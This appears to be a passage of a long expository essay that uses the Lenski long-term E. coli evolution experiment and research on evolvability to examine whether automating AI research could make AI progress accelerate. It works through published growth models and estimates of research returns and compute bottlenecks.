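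Johnson, Reddy and Desai review the evidence that beneficial mutations help less as fitness rises in *Epistasis and evolution* (2023). In the study they find most convincing, Wünsche and colleagues tracked beneficial mutations in bacteria from the long-term experiment and found that the average benefit fell sharply as fitness rose. If the mutations had only become rarer, the average benefit would have stayed the same.

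*The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014) compared several models with 50,000 generations of data and found that the slowing fitness curve barely distinguished between them. Even models in which mutations do not interact could produce it. Telling the models apart requires further evidence, such as how many mutations accumulate over time.

"Diminishing-returns epistasis" also describes the slowdown without explaining it. *Epistasis* (Jaeger, Fitzgerald and Harms, 2026) points out that epistasis is the gap between a measurement and a prediction, usually the prediction that the effects of mutations add together. The gap shows that the prediction was wrong, but not why. We need to know the mechanism to decide whether AI development should slow in the same way.

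One possible mechanism is a bottleneck. Cells make many substances in several steps, each carried out by a different enzyme (a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction). For two steps in a row, Johnson and colleagues give the output J as:

J = a / (1/E₁ + 1/E₂ + b)

E₁ and E₂ are the activities of the two enzymes, and a and b are constants. If a = 1, b = 0 and both activities are 1, the output is 0.5. Doubling E₁ raises the output to 0.67, a gain of 33 per cent. Doubling E₁ again gives 0.80, a gain of 20 per cent, and a third doubling gives 0.89, a gain of 11 per cent. The output cannot reach 1 unless the second enzyme improves too, however active the first becomes.

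Meanwhile, improvements to the second enzyme become more valuable. Doubling E₂ would have raised the output by 33 per cent at the start, but raises it by 80 per cent after the three doublings of E₁. Because of the bottleneck, improving one step makes further work on that step less valuable and work on the other more valuable. A computer program with two stages that run one after the other behaves the same way, since speeding up one stage does not shorten the other. AI development will have this source of diminishing returns wherever one stage has to wait for another.

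Bottlenecks can also produce increasing returns, but evolution experiments mostly find diminishing ones. Johnson and colleagues offer an explanation that they call speculative. Most beneficial mutations in these experiments may work by disabling genes that are useless in the laboratory. If a wasteful process needs two genes, disabling either stops the waste, so disabling the other adds nothing. Mutations that improve a core process of growth could behave differently. In one experiment they cite, a mutation that increased cobalt uptake helped faster-growing strains more than slower-growing ones. If this explanation is right, diminishing returns are typical of early adaptation to a new environment and may be weaker when organisms gain new functions.

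### Global epistasis as a result of counting

Mutations in unrelated genes often lose their benefit in a similar way as overall fitness rises. Biologists call this global epistasis, because they can predict a mutation's effect from the organism's fitness without knowing the particular genes involved. In yeast, harmful mutations also tend to do more harm in fitter strains.

Reddy and Desai (2021), in *Global epistasis emerges from a generic model of a complex trait*, show that this pattern can arise simply because fitness depends on many interactions between genes. Suppose there are 100 interactions, each of which adds one unit to fitness or subtracts one, and that a mutation reverses ten of them at random. A poorly adapted organism has 50 helpful interactions and 50 harmful ones. The mutation will on average reverse five of each, which leaves fitness unchanged. Suppose that selection then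 produces an organism with 70 helpful interactions and 30 harmful ones. The same mutation now reverses seven helpful and three harmful ones on average, which lowers fitness by 14 units and raises it by 6, a net loss of 8. The general formula for the average effect of a mutation is:

s = −2v(y − ȳ)

Here v is the fraction of interactions that the mutation affects, y is the organism's fitness and ȳ is the average fitness of all possible genotypes. In the example, v is 0.1 and y is 40 units above the average, so s = −8.

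Some mutations still help because, by chance, they reverse more harmful interactions than helpful ones. A random mutation has a 37 per cent chance of being beneficial in the poorly adapted organism and about a 4 per cent chance in the well-adapted one. This argument does not depend on DNA and should apply to random changes in any system with many interacting parts. It does not apply to changes made by a programmer who knows which parts already work and leaves them alone.

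The theory also predicts that the more steeply a mutation's average effect falls with fitness, the more its effect should vary between strains of equal fitness. Reddy and Desai tested this on earlier measurements of 91 mutations in about 145 yeast strains. The prediction explained about half of the differences in variability among the mutations that best met the theory's conditions, and 42 per cent among all the mutations. This is good support for the theory, although it leaves a lot unexplained.

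Global epistasis also seems to predict adaptation best among close relatives. Johnson and colleagues describe an experiment with four strains of *E. coli*, the two most different of which shared only 57 per cent of their genes. Within each strain, populations with lower initial fitness adapted faster, but this pattern did not hold between strains.

Whether improvement slows down or stops depends on how influence is spread across the genes. In Reddy and Desai's model of long-term evolution, some genes take part in many more interactions than others. Fitness above the average eventually grows as the fifth root of time, so it doubles only when the elapsed time has grown 32-fold. If every gene took part in the same share of interactions, fitness would level off sharply. The slow gains come from changes to genes of moderate influence, which can make a noticeable difference without disturbing too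 much that works.

### Competition between beneficial mutations

Because the bacteria do not exchange genes, beneficial mutations that arise in different cells cannot combine in one cell. Suppose one cell acquires a mutation that raises fitness by 5 per cent and another acquires one that raises it by 3 per cent. The descendants of both spread at the expense of the rest, but eventually they compete with each other, and those with the 5 per cent mutation win. The other mutation is then lost unless it arises again in the winning lineage. Biologists call this clonal interference.

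Clonal interference wastes improvements, but it does not by itself explain why progress keeps slowing. *From clonal interference to Poissonian interacting trajectories* (2024) proves that, in a model of clonal interference, fitness keeps rising at a positive average speed in the long run. Wiser and his co-authors had to combine clonal interference with diminishing returns to obtain the power law. AI developers can avoid much of the waste from clonal interference by merging compatible changes that were developed separately.

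Fitness valleys can slow a population down in another way. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (2026), a review, describes a model in which populations hop from one local peak (a design that no single mutation improves) to another. The waits between hops get longer, and fitness rises only with the logarithm of time, which in the long run is slower than any power law.

### How often blind search breaks its own record

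Search can slow down even without interacting genes or competing mutations. Imagine drawing designs at random, each independently of the others, and keeping the best one so far. The design drawn on trial n sets a record if it is the best of all n designs. Each of the n is equally likely to be the best, so the chance of a record is 1/n. The expected number of records after n trials is the sum of these chances:

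1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n ≈ ln n + 0.577

Counting the first trial as a record, this gives about 7.5 records after 1,000 trials and 14.4 after a million, so the first thousand trials produce more records than the next 999,000. The result is the same for any distribution of quality, as long as there are no ties.

The distribution of quality does determine how large the improvements are. If quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected best after n trials is n/(n + 1), a hyperbola with a ceiling like the one Wiser and his co-authors tried. If quality has no upper limit and exceptional designs are common enough, the best design can improve as a power law instead. Blind search can therefore produce either kind of curve, so slowing progress alone is not evidence of a ceiling.

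Bacteria have an advantage over a search that makes independent draws, because a mutant inherits nearly everything that worked in its parent. Independent draws correspond to an extreme case of Reddy and Desai's model, in which v = 1/2 for every gene and a mutation on average wipes out the organism's whole advantage. A developer who tries training settings at random also makes independent draws and can expect only about 2.3 more records for every tenfold increase in trials. This estimate does not apply to a developer who uses earlier results to choose what to try next.

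### Populations that departed from the pattern

The fitted curves leave out the experiment's most striking advance. The liquid in the flasks contains citrate to help the bacteria obtain iron. *E. coli* normally cannot feed on citrate when oxygen is present, but after about 31,000 generations some bacteria in one flask began to do so. They multiplied so much that the liquid became visibly cloudier.

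None of the other populations had evolved the ability to grow on citrate by generation 66,000, although Lenski notes that each had tested billions of mutations. The ability required a DNA rearrangement that switched on a transport protein, and efficient growth on citrate also required certain other mutations. The researchers exclude the citrate-eating population from the fitness measurements because the standard competitions do not work for it. The power law therefore describes how bacteria get better at living on glucose and cannot predict when a lineage will find a new food.

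Half of the populations evolved unusually high mutation rates. In the tests by Lenski and colleagues, three of the nine populations had rates roughly a hundred times the original, and all three were fitter than any of the other six. But fitness typically differed by only several per cent among the nine. If a hundred times as many mutations helped as much as a hundred times as many generations, these three populations would be about 55 per cent fitter under the power law. Extra mutations help much less than extra generations because most are useless or harmful, and the beneficial ones compete with one another.

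The population Ara+1 contradicts a simple version of diminishing returns. At generation 40,000, it was at least 4 per cent less fit than any of the other eight populations with normal mutation rates. If the benefit of new mutations depended only on current fitness, Ara+1 should have improved faster than the others. Instead it gained 2.5 per cent over the next 20,000 generations, while the others gained between 3.7 and 7.6 per cent. Among those eight, Lenski and colleagues found no significant relation between fitness at generation 40,000 and later improvement.

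Lenski and colleagues suspect that the cause is a mobile element, a stretch of DNA that inserts copies of itself elsewhere in the genome, which was unusually active in the population Ara+1. Such insertions tend to break genes, whereas smaller mutations can adjust them, so a population with many broken genes may have few useful adjustments left. The researchers call this a conjecture, but the measurements alone show that a low-fitness population does not always have easy improvements available.

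### How the measure of fitness affects the results

Comparisons between populations also depend on how researchers define fitness. *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* (Fink and Manhart, 2026) examines two common definitions. Fitness per generation is based on the ratio of the two competitors' growth rates, as in the long-term experiment. Fitness per cycle is the difference between the logarithms of their growth over one daily cycle.

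Suppose population A grows 150-fold in a day while the ancestor in the same flask grows 50-fold, and in another flask population B grows 90-fold while the ancestor grows 32-fold. A is fitter per cycle, since the natural logarithms of its growth and the ancestor's differ by 1.10, compared with 1.03 for B. But B is fitter per generation, since the ratio of those logarithms is 1.30, compared with 1.28 for A. The ancestor can grow by different amounts in the two flasks because some evolved bacteria use more glucose for each new cell and so leave less for their competitor.

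When Fink and Manhart recalculated fitness from the competitions against the ancestor, the long-term trend was the same under both definitions. But the two definitions ranked the populations differently at almost every time point and gave different answers for which population was the fittest overall. The slow, continuing rise in fitness is therefore better supported than any claim about which population is ahead, including the claims about Ara+1 and the populations with high mutation rates, which Lenski and colleagues based only on the ratio.

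The two definitions of fitness could have shown different trends. Fink and Manhart also simulated bacteria that started growing sooner and grew faster, but gradually produced fewer cells from the same food. Fitness per cycle soon levelled off, while fitness per generation continued to rise. Epistasis can also depend on the definition. If two mutations each shorten the delay before growth, their effects on fitness per cycle simply add up, but their effects on fitness per generation seem to strengthen each other.

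AI test scores have the same problem. A model that improves from 90 to 99 per cent correct gains nine points, one fewer than a model that improves from 50 to 60 per cent, but it cuts its errors by a factor of 10 rather than 1.25. Progress can therefore appear to slow down when we count points and speed up when we measure the factor by which errors fall.

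## When do shrinking gains stop AI progress from accelerating?

The bacteria in Lenski's experiment gain fitness more slowly as they become fitter. AI research also gets harder once researchers have found the easy improvements, but better AI systems can speed up the research. AI progress accelerates if this speedup outweighs the added difficulty.

### Two competing effects

The research organisation Forethought illustrates the two effects with a toy model in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Suppose AI systems do all AI research on a fixed number of chips. At first the chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough ideas to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers.

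If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes eighteen, the three doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months. Progress slows because the work triples each time while the number of researchers only doubles. If the later doublings take 3 and 4.5 papers instead, they last 1.5 and 1.125 months, so progress speeds up even though each doubling still takes more work than the last.

A growth equation covers the cases in between. Let A be the capability of AI systems and S the amount of research effort. If β measures how quickly improvements get harder, then:

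dA/dt = cSA^(1 − β)

With β = 0, a constant research effort makes A grow by a constant percentage each year. With a positive β, the percentage falls as A rises. Now suppose that research effort itself grows with capability, as A^λ. Putting the constants together as k gives:

dA/dt = kA^(1 + λ − β)

Dividing by A gives the proportional growth rate, kA^(λ − β). It rises with A if λ is larger than β and falls if λ is smaller. The returns ratio, r = λ/β, therefore separates three outcomes. With β = 1 they look like this:

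| λ | r | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.87 times as long | Accelerates |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | The same | Grows exponentially at a steady rate |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.23 times as long | Slows down |

The last two columns follow from the growth rate. Doubling time is proportional to A^(β − λ), so each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes a year. If λ is 1.2, the equation implies that infinitely many doublings would occur within 7.7 years. No real system can do that, so the equation must eventually stop applying. If λ is 0.7, progress never stops, but the tenth doubling takes six and a half years.

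The ratio r determines whether progress accelerates, but not how fast it is. In one of Forethought's examples, r is 0.7 and the first doubling after AI takes over the research lasts a month. Each later doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the one before. The figure is 35 rather than 23 per cent because Forethought sets λ to 1, which makes β about 1.43. Even with this slowdown, AI software becomes about 30 times as capable in under a year.

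### The bacterial curve as a growth equation

The power law that fits the bacteria, w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.0950, can take the same form. Differentiating it and replacing t with the corresponding fitness gives the proportional growth per generation:

(1/w) dw/dt = 0.00049 w^(−10.5)

Here β is 10.5 and λ is zero, so r is also zero. After 50,000 generations, fitness is about 1.7 and is growing roughly 260 times more slowly than at the start.

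The feedback term is missing because fitter bacteria are no better at searching for improvements. The daily transfer to a fresh flask fixes the number of generations per day, however fast the cells could grow. The glucose supply limits the number of cells that can mutate, and mutations are as random in a fit cell as in an unfit one. For r to reach 1, doubling fitness would have to increase the rate of search nearly 1,500-fold.

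Shrinking gains alone therefore do not determine whether AI progress slows down, which also depends on λ. The bacterial curve shows how increasing difficulty slows a process with no feedback, and a finding that AI improvements are getting harder likewise provides information only about β.

The bacterial β of 10.5 cannot be meaningfully compared with the value of 1 in the table because, as Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the level of a technology has no natural units. If biologists reported w^10.5 instead of w, the same bacteria would have a β of 1. Squaring a measure of capability halves both λ and β but leaves r unchanged, so r, unlike β, can be compared across fields. This works only when one measure is a power of the other. A test score capped at 100 per cent, for example, will level off whatever the value of r.

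### Thorstad's case against an intelligence explosion

The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), they compared the growth of various technologies with the number of researchers working on them. Progress per researcher had fallen in almost every field they examined. For example, by the time of the study, doubling the number of transistors on a computer chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

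*Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), by the philosopher David Thorstad, relies partly on this work. He argues that an intelligence explosion requires growth to keep accelerating until machines far exceed human ability, and that such a strong claim needs strong evidence. He finds the existing arguments for it too weak and gives several reasons to expect the opposite, including that ideas get harder to find, that a single slow step can hold up the whole process, and that physical resources are limited. He adds that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the resources used to produce it. In chess, for instance, exponential growth in computing power has produced only roughly steady gains in playing strength.

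Thorstad is right to ask for evidence of the growth rate, since Good's argument offered none. But the point about ideas concerns only β, and the chip industry shows that β alone is weak evidence about whether progress will accelerate. Chip density doubled about every two years, which makes about 20 doublings over the roughly four decades that Bloom and his co-authors cover. The number of researchers grew 18-fold, or just over four doublings, so each doubling of research effort came with about five doublings of density. Forethought cites similar estimates for the price of computing power, about 7 historically and 5 for graphics chips, but warns that they may be too high. If chips had done the research in proportion to their power, r would have been about 5 and progress would have accelerated enormously. But people did most of the research, so λ was small, and keeping a steady pace required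 more and more researchers.

Forethought accepts that physical limits must eventually bring r down to zero, as they must, so the disagreement is about how far away those limits are. Forethought sees no reason to expect them just above the human level, because humans are probably only the first animals clever enough to do science, not the cleverest possible.

The slow rise of intelligence with computing power is a more serious objection, because it could make λ small. One answer is that research can speed up without any AI system becoming more intelligent. In Forethought's toy model, the number of researchers grows while their ability stays the same. But more copies may be a poor substitute for better researchers. Tadepalli observes that the standard growth model implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development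 of OpenAI's first GPT models. He finds this implausible.

### Estimates for AI software

Economists can estimate r before AI systems do all the research. If a technology improves at a steady percentage rate while its research effort also grows, the growth in effort must be just enough to offset the increasing difficulty of improving it. Dividing the technology's growth rate by the growth rate of the effort therefore gives the number of times the technology's performance doubles for each doubling of research effort. This number would be r if AI systems later took over all the research and their research effort grew in proportion to the software's efficiency.

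The research group Epoch AI has made most of the estimates for software. Forethought and Tadepalli collect these:

| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | – |
| Computer vision | 1.3 | 0.7–2.1 |
| Learning from less data in video games | 1.6 | – |
| Language models | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | – |

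The estimates for vision and language models come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by Ho and Whitfill, who do not consider such figures reliable. They argue that the debate rests on weaker data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments would be the best way to improve on them.

Most of the evidence measures training efficiency, or how much less computing power developers need to train a system of a given quality. But the number of AI researchers that a set of chips can run depends on how much computing power a trained system uses, and training and running efficiency may improve at different rates. On the other hand, the figures leave out new abilities and improvements that developers make after the main training. Forethought raises its best guess to between 1 and 4 to allow for these. A later Forethought paper, *How quick and big would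 a software intelligence explosion be*, uses a central value of 1.2 with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

Tadepalli tries to directly measure the cost of running AI systems. He combines four estimates of efficiency growth, giving the most weight to the falling price of running models that reach a fixed score on a science test. The combined rate is 0.92 per year on a logarithmic scale, or about a 2.5-fold annual gain. Staff at leading AI companies grew at 0.86 per year, so r is 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07.

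The value of r depends heavily on the choice of estimate. The price data alone would give r = 1.17 / 0.86 = 1.36, which implies that AI progress accelerates. The lowest of the four estimates, from a study of which improvements work at any scale of computing, would give r = 0.09 / 0.86 = 0.10, which implies that it does not. Both estimates are reasonable attempts to measure almost the same thing.

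Tadepalli also adds a condition that the simple equation leaves out. The share of research tasks that only people can do must shrink fast enough for progress to keep accelerating. Cheaper AI labour does not speed up these tasks, so they eventually limit overall research output. In his baseline model, if AI systems can do half of the tasks, even unlimited AI labour raises output only about sixfold. If they can do 90 per cent, the limit is about 370 times the original output.

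To estimate how fast it shrinks, he uses measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a task's length by how long people take to do it, then finds the length at which a model succeeds half of the time. This length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He combines this trend with assumptions about how research work divides into long and short tasks, and gets a returns ratio of 3.45 for capability. That is well above the threshold, so efficiency is more likely to be the obstacle.

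Because the data are so uncertain, Tadepalli repeated the calculation 200,000 times with values drawn at random from plausible ranges. Both ratios exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of the draws. He warns against reading this as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the result depends on the ranges he chose and the model leaves out the computing power that experiments need.

### Fixed computing power

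AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments used about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024. All the historical estimates of r come from a period when computing power was growing quickly. If it had stayed fixed, the same researchers might have discovered much less. For this reason, Forethought lowers its best guess for r from 1–4 to about 0.5–2, which leaves the threshold inside the range.

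How much a fixed supply matters depends on whether more thinking can replace experiments. Economists often write research output as:

R = (½C^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

C is computing power for experiments and L is the labour of researchers, human or AI, with both set to 1 today. A negative ρ means neither can fully replace the other. If L grows without limit while C stays at 1, L^ρ shrinks towards zero and R approaches a ceiling of 2^(−1/ρ). With ρ = −0.2 the ceiling is 2^5, or 32, close to the roughly 30-fold limit in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*. With ρ = −1 it is 2, and with ρ = −0.05 it is about a million. If ρ is positive, there is no ceiling.

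Even a 32-fold ceiling on research effort would allow a large speed-up. Forethought estimates that the efficiency of AI software doubles about every six months. At 32 times that pace, it would double about every six days. But once research effort reaches the ceiling, better AI can't increase it any further, so the feedback λ falls to zero and progress slows as research gets harder.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a less restrictive formula for technology in general, in which research effort is C^0.7 × P^0.3, where C is thinking and P is physical labour and equipment. Research effort has no ceiling under this formula, but holding P fixed multiplies λ by 0.7. An r of 1.2 would fall to 0.84, and r would have to start above 1.43 for progress to accelerate.

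*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, 2025) estimates how well labour can replace computing power. Its main model suggests that labour can replace it easily. A second model, which accounts for the growing amount of computing power needed for experiments on the largest systems, suggests that labour can hardly replace it at all. The data are too limited to choose between the models, so the answer depends on whether progress requires experiments at full scale.

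Forethought gives several reasons why a limited supply of chips might not stop AI progress from accelerating. More efficient algorithms let the same chips run more experiments. Researchers can also test ideas on small models and extrapolate, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. With abundant AI labour, they could design each experiment more carefully and stop it as soon as the result was clear.

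However, small experiments may miss the most valuable ideas. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes research which found that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most computing power to find and test. Tadepalli's lowest estimate of efficiency growth also supports this. The improvements in that study raised efficiency 6,930-fold in total between 2012 and 2023, but only about 2.6-fold came from changes that help equally at every scale.

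Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals T × min(A, T), where T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. If T stays at 100, improving A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but improving A further adds nothing. They also offer a less restrictive explanation for the historical pattern. Developers expected to have bigger computers every year, so they had good reason to look for algorithms that suited bigger computers. If the supply of compute were fixed, they would look for other kinds of improvement, and nobody knows how much they would find.

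The time needed to train each new system is another obstacle. Large training runs take months, and even a faster researcher has to wait for the result. Forethought replies that developers could use some of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If efficiency rose 30-fold, for example, they could train a system with ten times as much effective computing power in a third of the time. Using part of the gains this way would delay an acceleration but not prevent it, as long as efficiency keeps rising fast enough to allow both shorter training and more effective computing power.

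### How strong is the feedback today?

The estimates of r so far apply to a future in which AI systems do all or nearly all of the research. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask how much each improvement in today's AI adds to research. They measure capability with Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests into one score. They roughly estimate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15 per cent.

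Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7 and 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Studies at that time did not clearly show that AI made programmers faster. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this figure is very probably too high, but even a fourfold gain over 16 points is only about 9 per cent per point, which would make r about 0.6 in the growth equation.

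The average may hide a recent increase, as the same researchers recognise. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the rate would be 19 per cent per point, which is above the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, so AI's contribution is changing quickly. In a note for METR (2026), two of the researchers write that they do not find the evidence for any of the possible bottlenecks overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI is already speeding up the company's development work, though AI systems cannot yet design and build their successors on their own.

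Reported productivity may be a poor guide to finished work, because coding activity can rise without an equal rise in finished software. *From Grind to Grasp* cites a rise in activity on GitHub, a site where programmers store code. GitHub recorded 7.38 billion saved changes in September 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier.

When AI speeds up only part of the work, the rest can become a bottleneck. Suppose that writing code is 40 per cent of the work of releasing software, and that AI makes coding three times as fast and nothing else faster. The total time falls to 0.6 + 0.4 / 3 = 0.73 of what it was, and releases rise by 36 per cent. Even instant coding would raise releases by only 67 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, and AI research differs from ordinary software development, but AI companies also have to test, review and combine what their models write. Measures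 of code written are therefore likely to overstate λ. If a company automated the remaining steps, λ could rise suddenly.

### Delays and limited opportunities

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) builds these losses into a model of the whole development process. The model multiplies how much an improvement in AI raises later research productivity by the fraction of that gain that survives testing, training and deployment, then compares the result with how quickly further improvements get harder. Improvements amplify one another if the first quantity is larger, so the ratio of the two plays the same part as r.

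The model also includes the delay before an improvement in one system helps to produce the next. This delay limits how fast improvements can amplify one another, but doesn't affect whether they do. Suppose the ratio is 1.2 and the delay is half a year. Each cycle can multiply the effect of a small improvement by at most 1.2, so the effect takes at least 1.9 years to double, however many researchers are at work. Hiring more researchers speeds up progress but does not change the ratio, so fast progress is not evidence of amplification. Amplification that has just begun may also look like ordinary progress.

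Burtsev also argues that improvements get harder without limit as a research approach nears its best possible result, so the ratio must eventually fall below 1 again. A new approach could then start another period of acceleration. AI progress might come in several such bursts, much as the bacterial population that evolved the ability to eat citrate departed from a slowing curve.

In his simulations, feedback speeds up progress even when the ratio stays below 1. Without feedback, the simulated AI takes 96 years to reach a level he labels superintelligence. With weak feedback it takes 74 years, and with feedback strong enough to push the ratio far above 1 it takes five. He chose the feedback strengths to show the range of possible behaviour, so these figures are not forecasts.

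Measuring the ratio at a single company could also miss amplification across the industry. Suppose an improvement at either of two companies leads to later improvements 0.8 times as large at that company and 0.3 times as large at its rival, which copies some of the ideas. Each company's own ratio is below 1, but across both companies, each improvement leads to later improvements that total 1.1 times its size.

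## Can the ability to evolve itself evolve?

The growth equation for Lenski's bacteria has no feedback term, but lineages differ in how readily they adapt, and their descendants can inherit this difference. If natural selection favoured the more adaptable lineages, evolution would gradually improve its own means of improvement, which is φ in Han and colleagues' equations.

Evolvability is hard to select for because selection depends on how well organisms survive and reproduce now. *Adaptive evolvability through direct selection instead of indirect, second-order selection* (Andreas Wagner, 2022) considers a mutation that affects only evolvability. Such a mutation does nothing for the cell that carries it, and matters only if one of the cell's descendants acquires a second mutation that is useful because of the first. That may take many generations, since organisms often acquire less than one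 new mutation each time they copy their DNA. Until then, the carriers do no better than their neighbours and may die out by chance. Biologists call selection on a mutation's direct effects first-order, and selection through the mutations that follow it second-order. Second-order selection is weaker in that it works only under restrictive conditions.

### Selection among lineages

Suppose lineage A grows faster, but lineage B more often produces mutants that resist antibiotics. Each time an antibiotic arrives, A has a 50 per cent chance of surviving and B has a 90 per cent chance. The chance of surviving ten antibiotics is 0.1 per cent for A and 35 per cent for B. If survivors also take over the space left by extinct lineages, adaptable lineages multiply much as fit cells do.

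This works only if B lasts until the antibiotic arrives. If the two lineages share a flask and A grows 2 per cent relative to B every generation, A outnumbers B by about 20,000 to one after 500 generations. Selection among cells can therefore eliminate an adaptable lineage long before its adaptability becomes useful.

In *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025) avoided this problem by keeping lineages apart. They used *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, a bacterium with two forms, each of which creates conditions that favour the other. Cells that overproduce cellulose form a mat on the surface of still liquid, where there is oxygen. Mutants that make no cellulose then do well by colonising the mat. When these mutants grow alone, they use up the oxygen in the liquid, which favours mat-forming mutants again.

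The researchers started four groups of eight lineages, each lineage in its own glass vessel. A mat-forming lineage had six days to produce mutants without cellulose, which then had three days to produce mat-forming mutants. After each round the researchers picked a single colony of the required form to start the next, so every change of form needed a new mutation. A lineage that failed to produce the required form went extinct, and a copy of a randomly chosen surviving lineage replaced it.

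In two of the groups, a lineage took over after losing the use of a DNA repair gene. The genome-wide mutation rate in these lineages was 300 times the original in one group and 350 times in the other. In a third group, every lineage failed at round 48 and the group died out.

The remaining group ran for 80 rounds and evolved a more specific way of changing form. Of its 520 successful changes of form, 306 came from mutations affecting a single regulatory gene, and 186 of those added or removed copies of the same seven-letter stretch of DNA, GGTGCCC. Cells read a gene three letters at a time, so one extra copy shifts the reading of everything after it. This disables the gene, and the cell then makes cellulose. Losing the copy restores the gene, and so does gaining two more, because the 21 extra letters are a multiple of three.

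Repeated stretches of DNA tend to slip out of alignment during copying, so the new strand gains or loses a repeat. The more repeats there are, the more often this happens. In cells with six copies of the repeat, mutations of this kind in the gene were more than 10,000 times as frequent as in the ancestor, but the mutation rate in the rest of the genome had not changed. As cells came to rely on the repeat to change form, extinctions fell from 26 to 10 per cent per round.

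None of this required foresight. Before the successful lineage took over, it had acquired 24 mutations in or next to the gene, each of which produced the form needed at the time. Some damaged the gene's product, and others compensated by making the cell use the gene more, eventually 30 times as much as the ancestor did. Heavy use makes DNA more prone to slips, so mutations that spread for their immediate benefit also made the first duplication more likely. Many other lineages had met the same challenges through different mutations and ended up unable to change back.

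Barnett's team then made the test harder. They started 32 lineages from a cell with one extra copy of the repeat, cut the population size 30-fold, and allowed only 24 hours for each change. Every lineage that made the first change by losing its extra copy went extinct in the next round. After ten rounds, the survivors had eight extra copies on average, and some had 16.

Fast switching had another benefit. When bacteria lost their cellulose through a change in the repeat, 21 per cent of the changes came with an additional mutation elsewhere, compared with 6 per cent when they lost it in other ways. This is probably because cells that switch early have more of the six days left to adapt to other aspects of their surroundings. Some of the additional mutations raised fitness.

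The result depended on three features of the design. The same two challenges kept returning, so a mechanism that had helped before would help again. Successful lineages replaced failed ones, and all four groups would have died out early if they hadn't. The experiment also lasted long enough for lineages with the same outward form to accumulate different mutations. Barnett and colleagues call their regime contrived and think such strict conditions are rare in nature. They argue that disease-causing bacteria face something similar, because the immune system attacks them repeatedly and only a few cells pass from one host to the next. Such bacteria often have the same kind of repeats in genes that affect how they interact with the host. AI developers can create these conditions deliberately, for example by selecting agents based on how well their descendants do.

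### When the less fit bacteria won

Second-order selection can also occur without anyone imposing it. Woods, Barrick and colleagues (2011), in *Second-order selection for evolvability in a large Escherichia coli population*, revived frozen bacteria from generation 500 of one of Lenski's flasks. They knew which mutations later took over the population, so they could tell the eventual winners from the eventual losers. All were fitter than the ancestor, but the winners were 6.3 per cent less fit than the losers. Had that gap persisted, the winners would have gone extinct within about 350 generations.

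To test whether the winners had just been lucky, the researchers started ten new populations from each of two winners and two losers and let them evolve separately for 883 generations. By the end, the winners' descendants were on average 2.1 per cent fitter than the losers'. The winners had not mutated faster, since four sequenced descendants of winners had acquired 16 mutations and four descendants of losers 15.

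The difference came from epistasis. Mutations in *spoT*, which regulates many other genes, appeared in 6 of the winners' 20 populations and in none of the losers' 20. Inserting such a mutation raised a winner's fitness considerably but had no significant effect in a loser, apparently because an earlier beneficial mutation had cancelled the advantage. The losers had improved faster at first through a mutation that blocked one of the best later improvements. Most of the winners' populations had no *spoT* mutations, so other interactions probably contributed too.

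*Survivability Is More Fundamental Than Evolvability* points out a gap in this evidence. Woods and colleagues measured fitness in one-day competitions at the start and end, but never let winners and losers compete in the same flask for the whole period. The winners needed more than one beneficial mutation to catch up, because after the first they would still have been about 4.5 per cent behind. The replays therefore show that the winners had more potential, but not how often they would have survived long enough to use it.

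*Evolution of evolvability in rapidly adapting populations* (Ferrare and Good, 2024) provides a theory of when such lineages survive. Because of clonal interference, a lineage in a large population usually needs several more beneficial mutations before it can take over, so the size of those later benefits affects which lineage wins. In the model, a mutation that makes later ones more beneficial can spread even if it reduces fitness by more than a typical successful mutation increases it. But selection favors it only for its effect on the next few mutations, because they determine which lineage wins.

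In the theory, a lineage can also become more evolvable if its later mutations are more beneficial or more frequent. At least in large populations, a modest increase in the benefit of later mutations can help a lineage as much as a typical beneficial mutation does, while the mutation rate would have to rise by several orders of magnitude to have the same effect.

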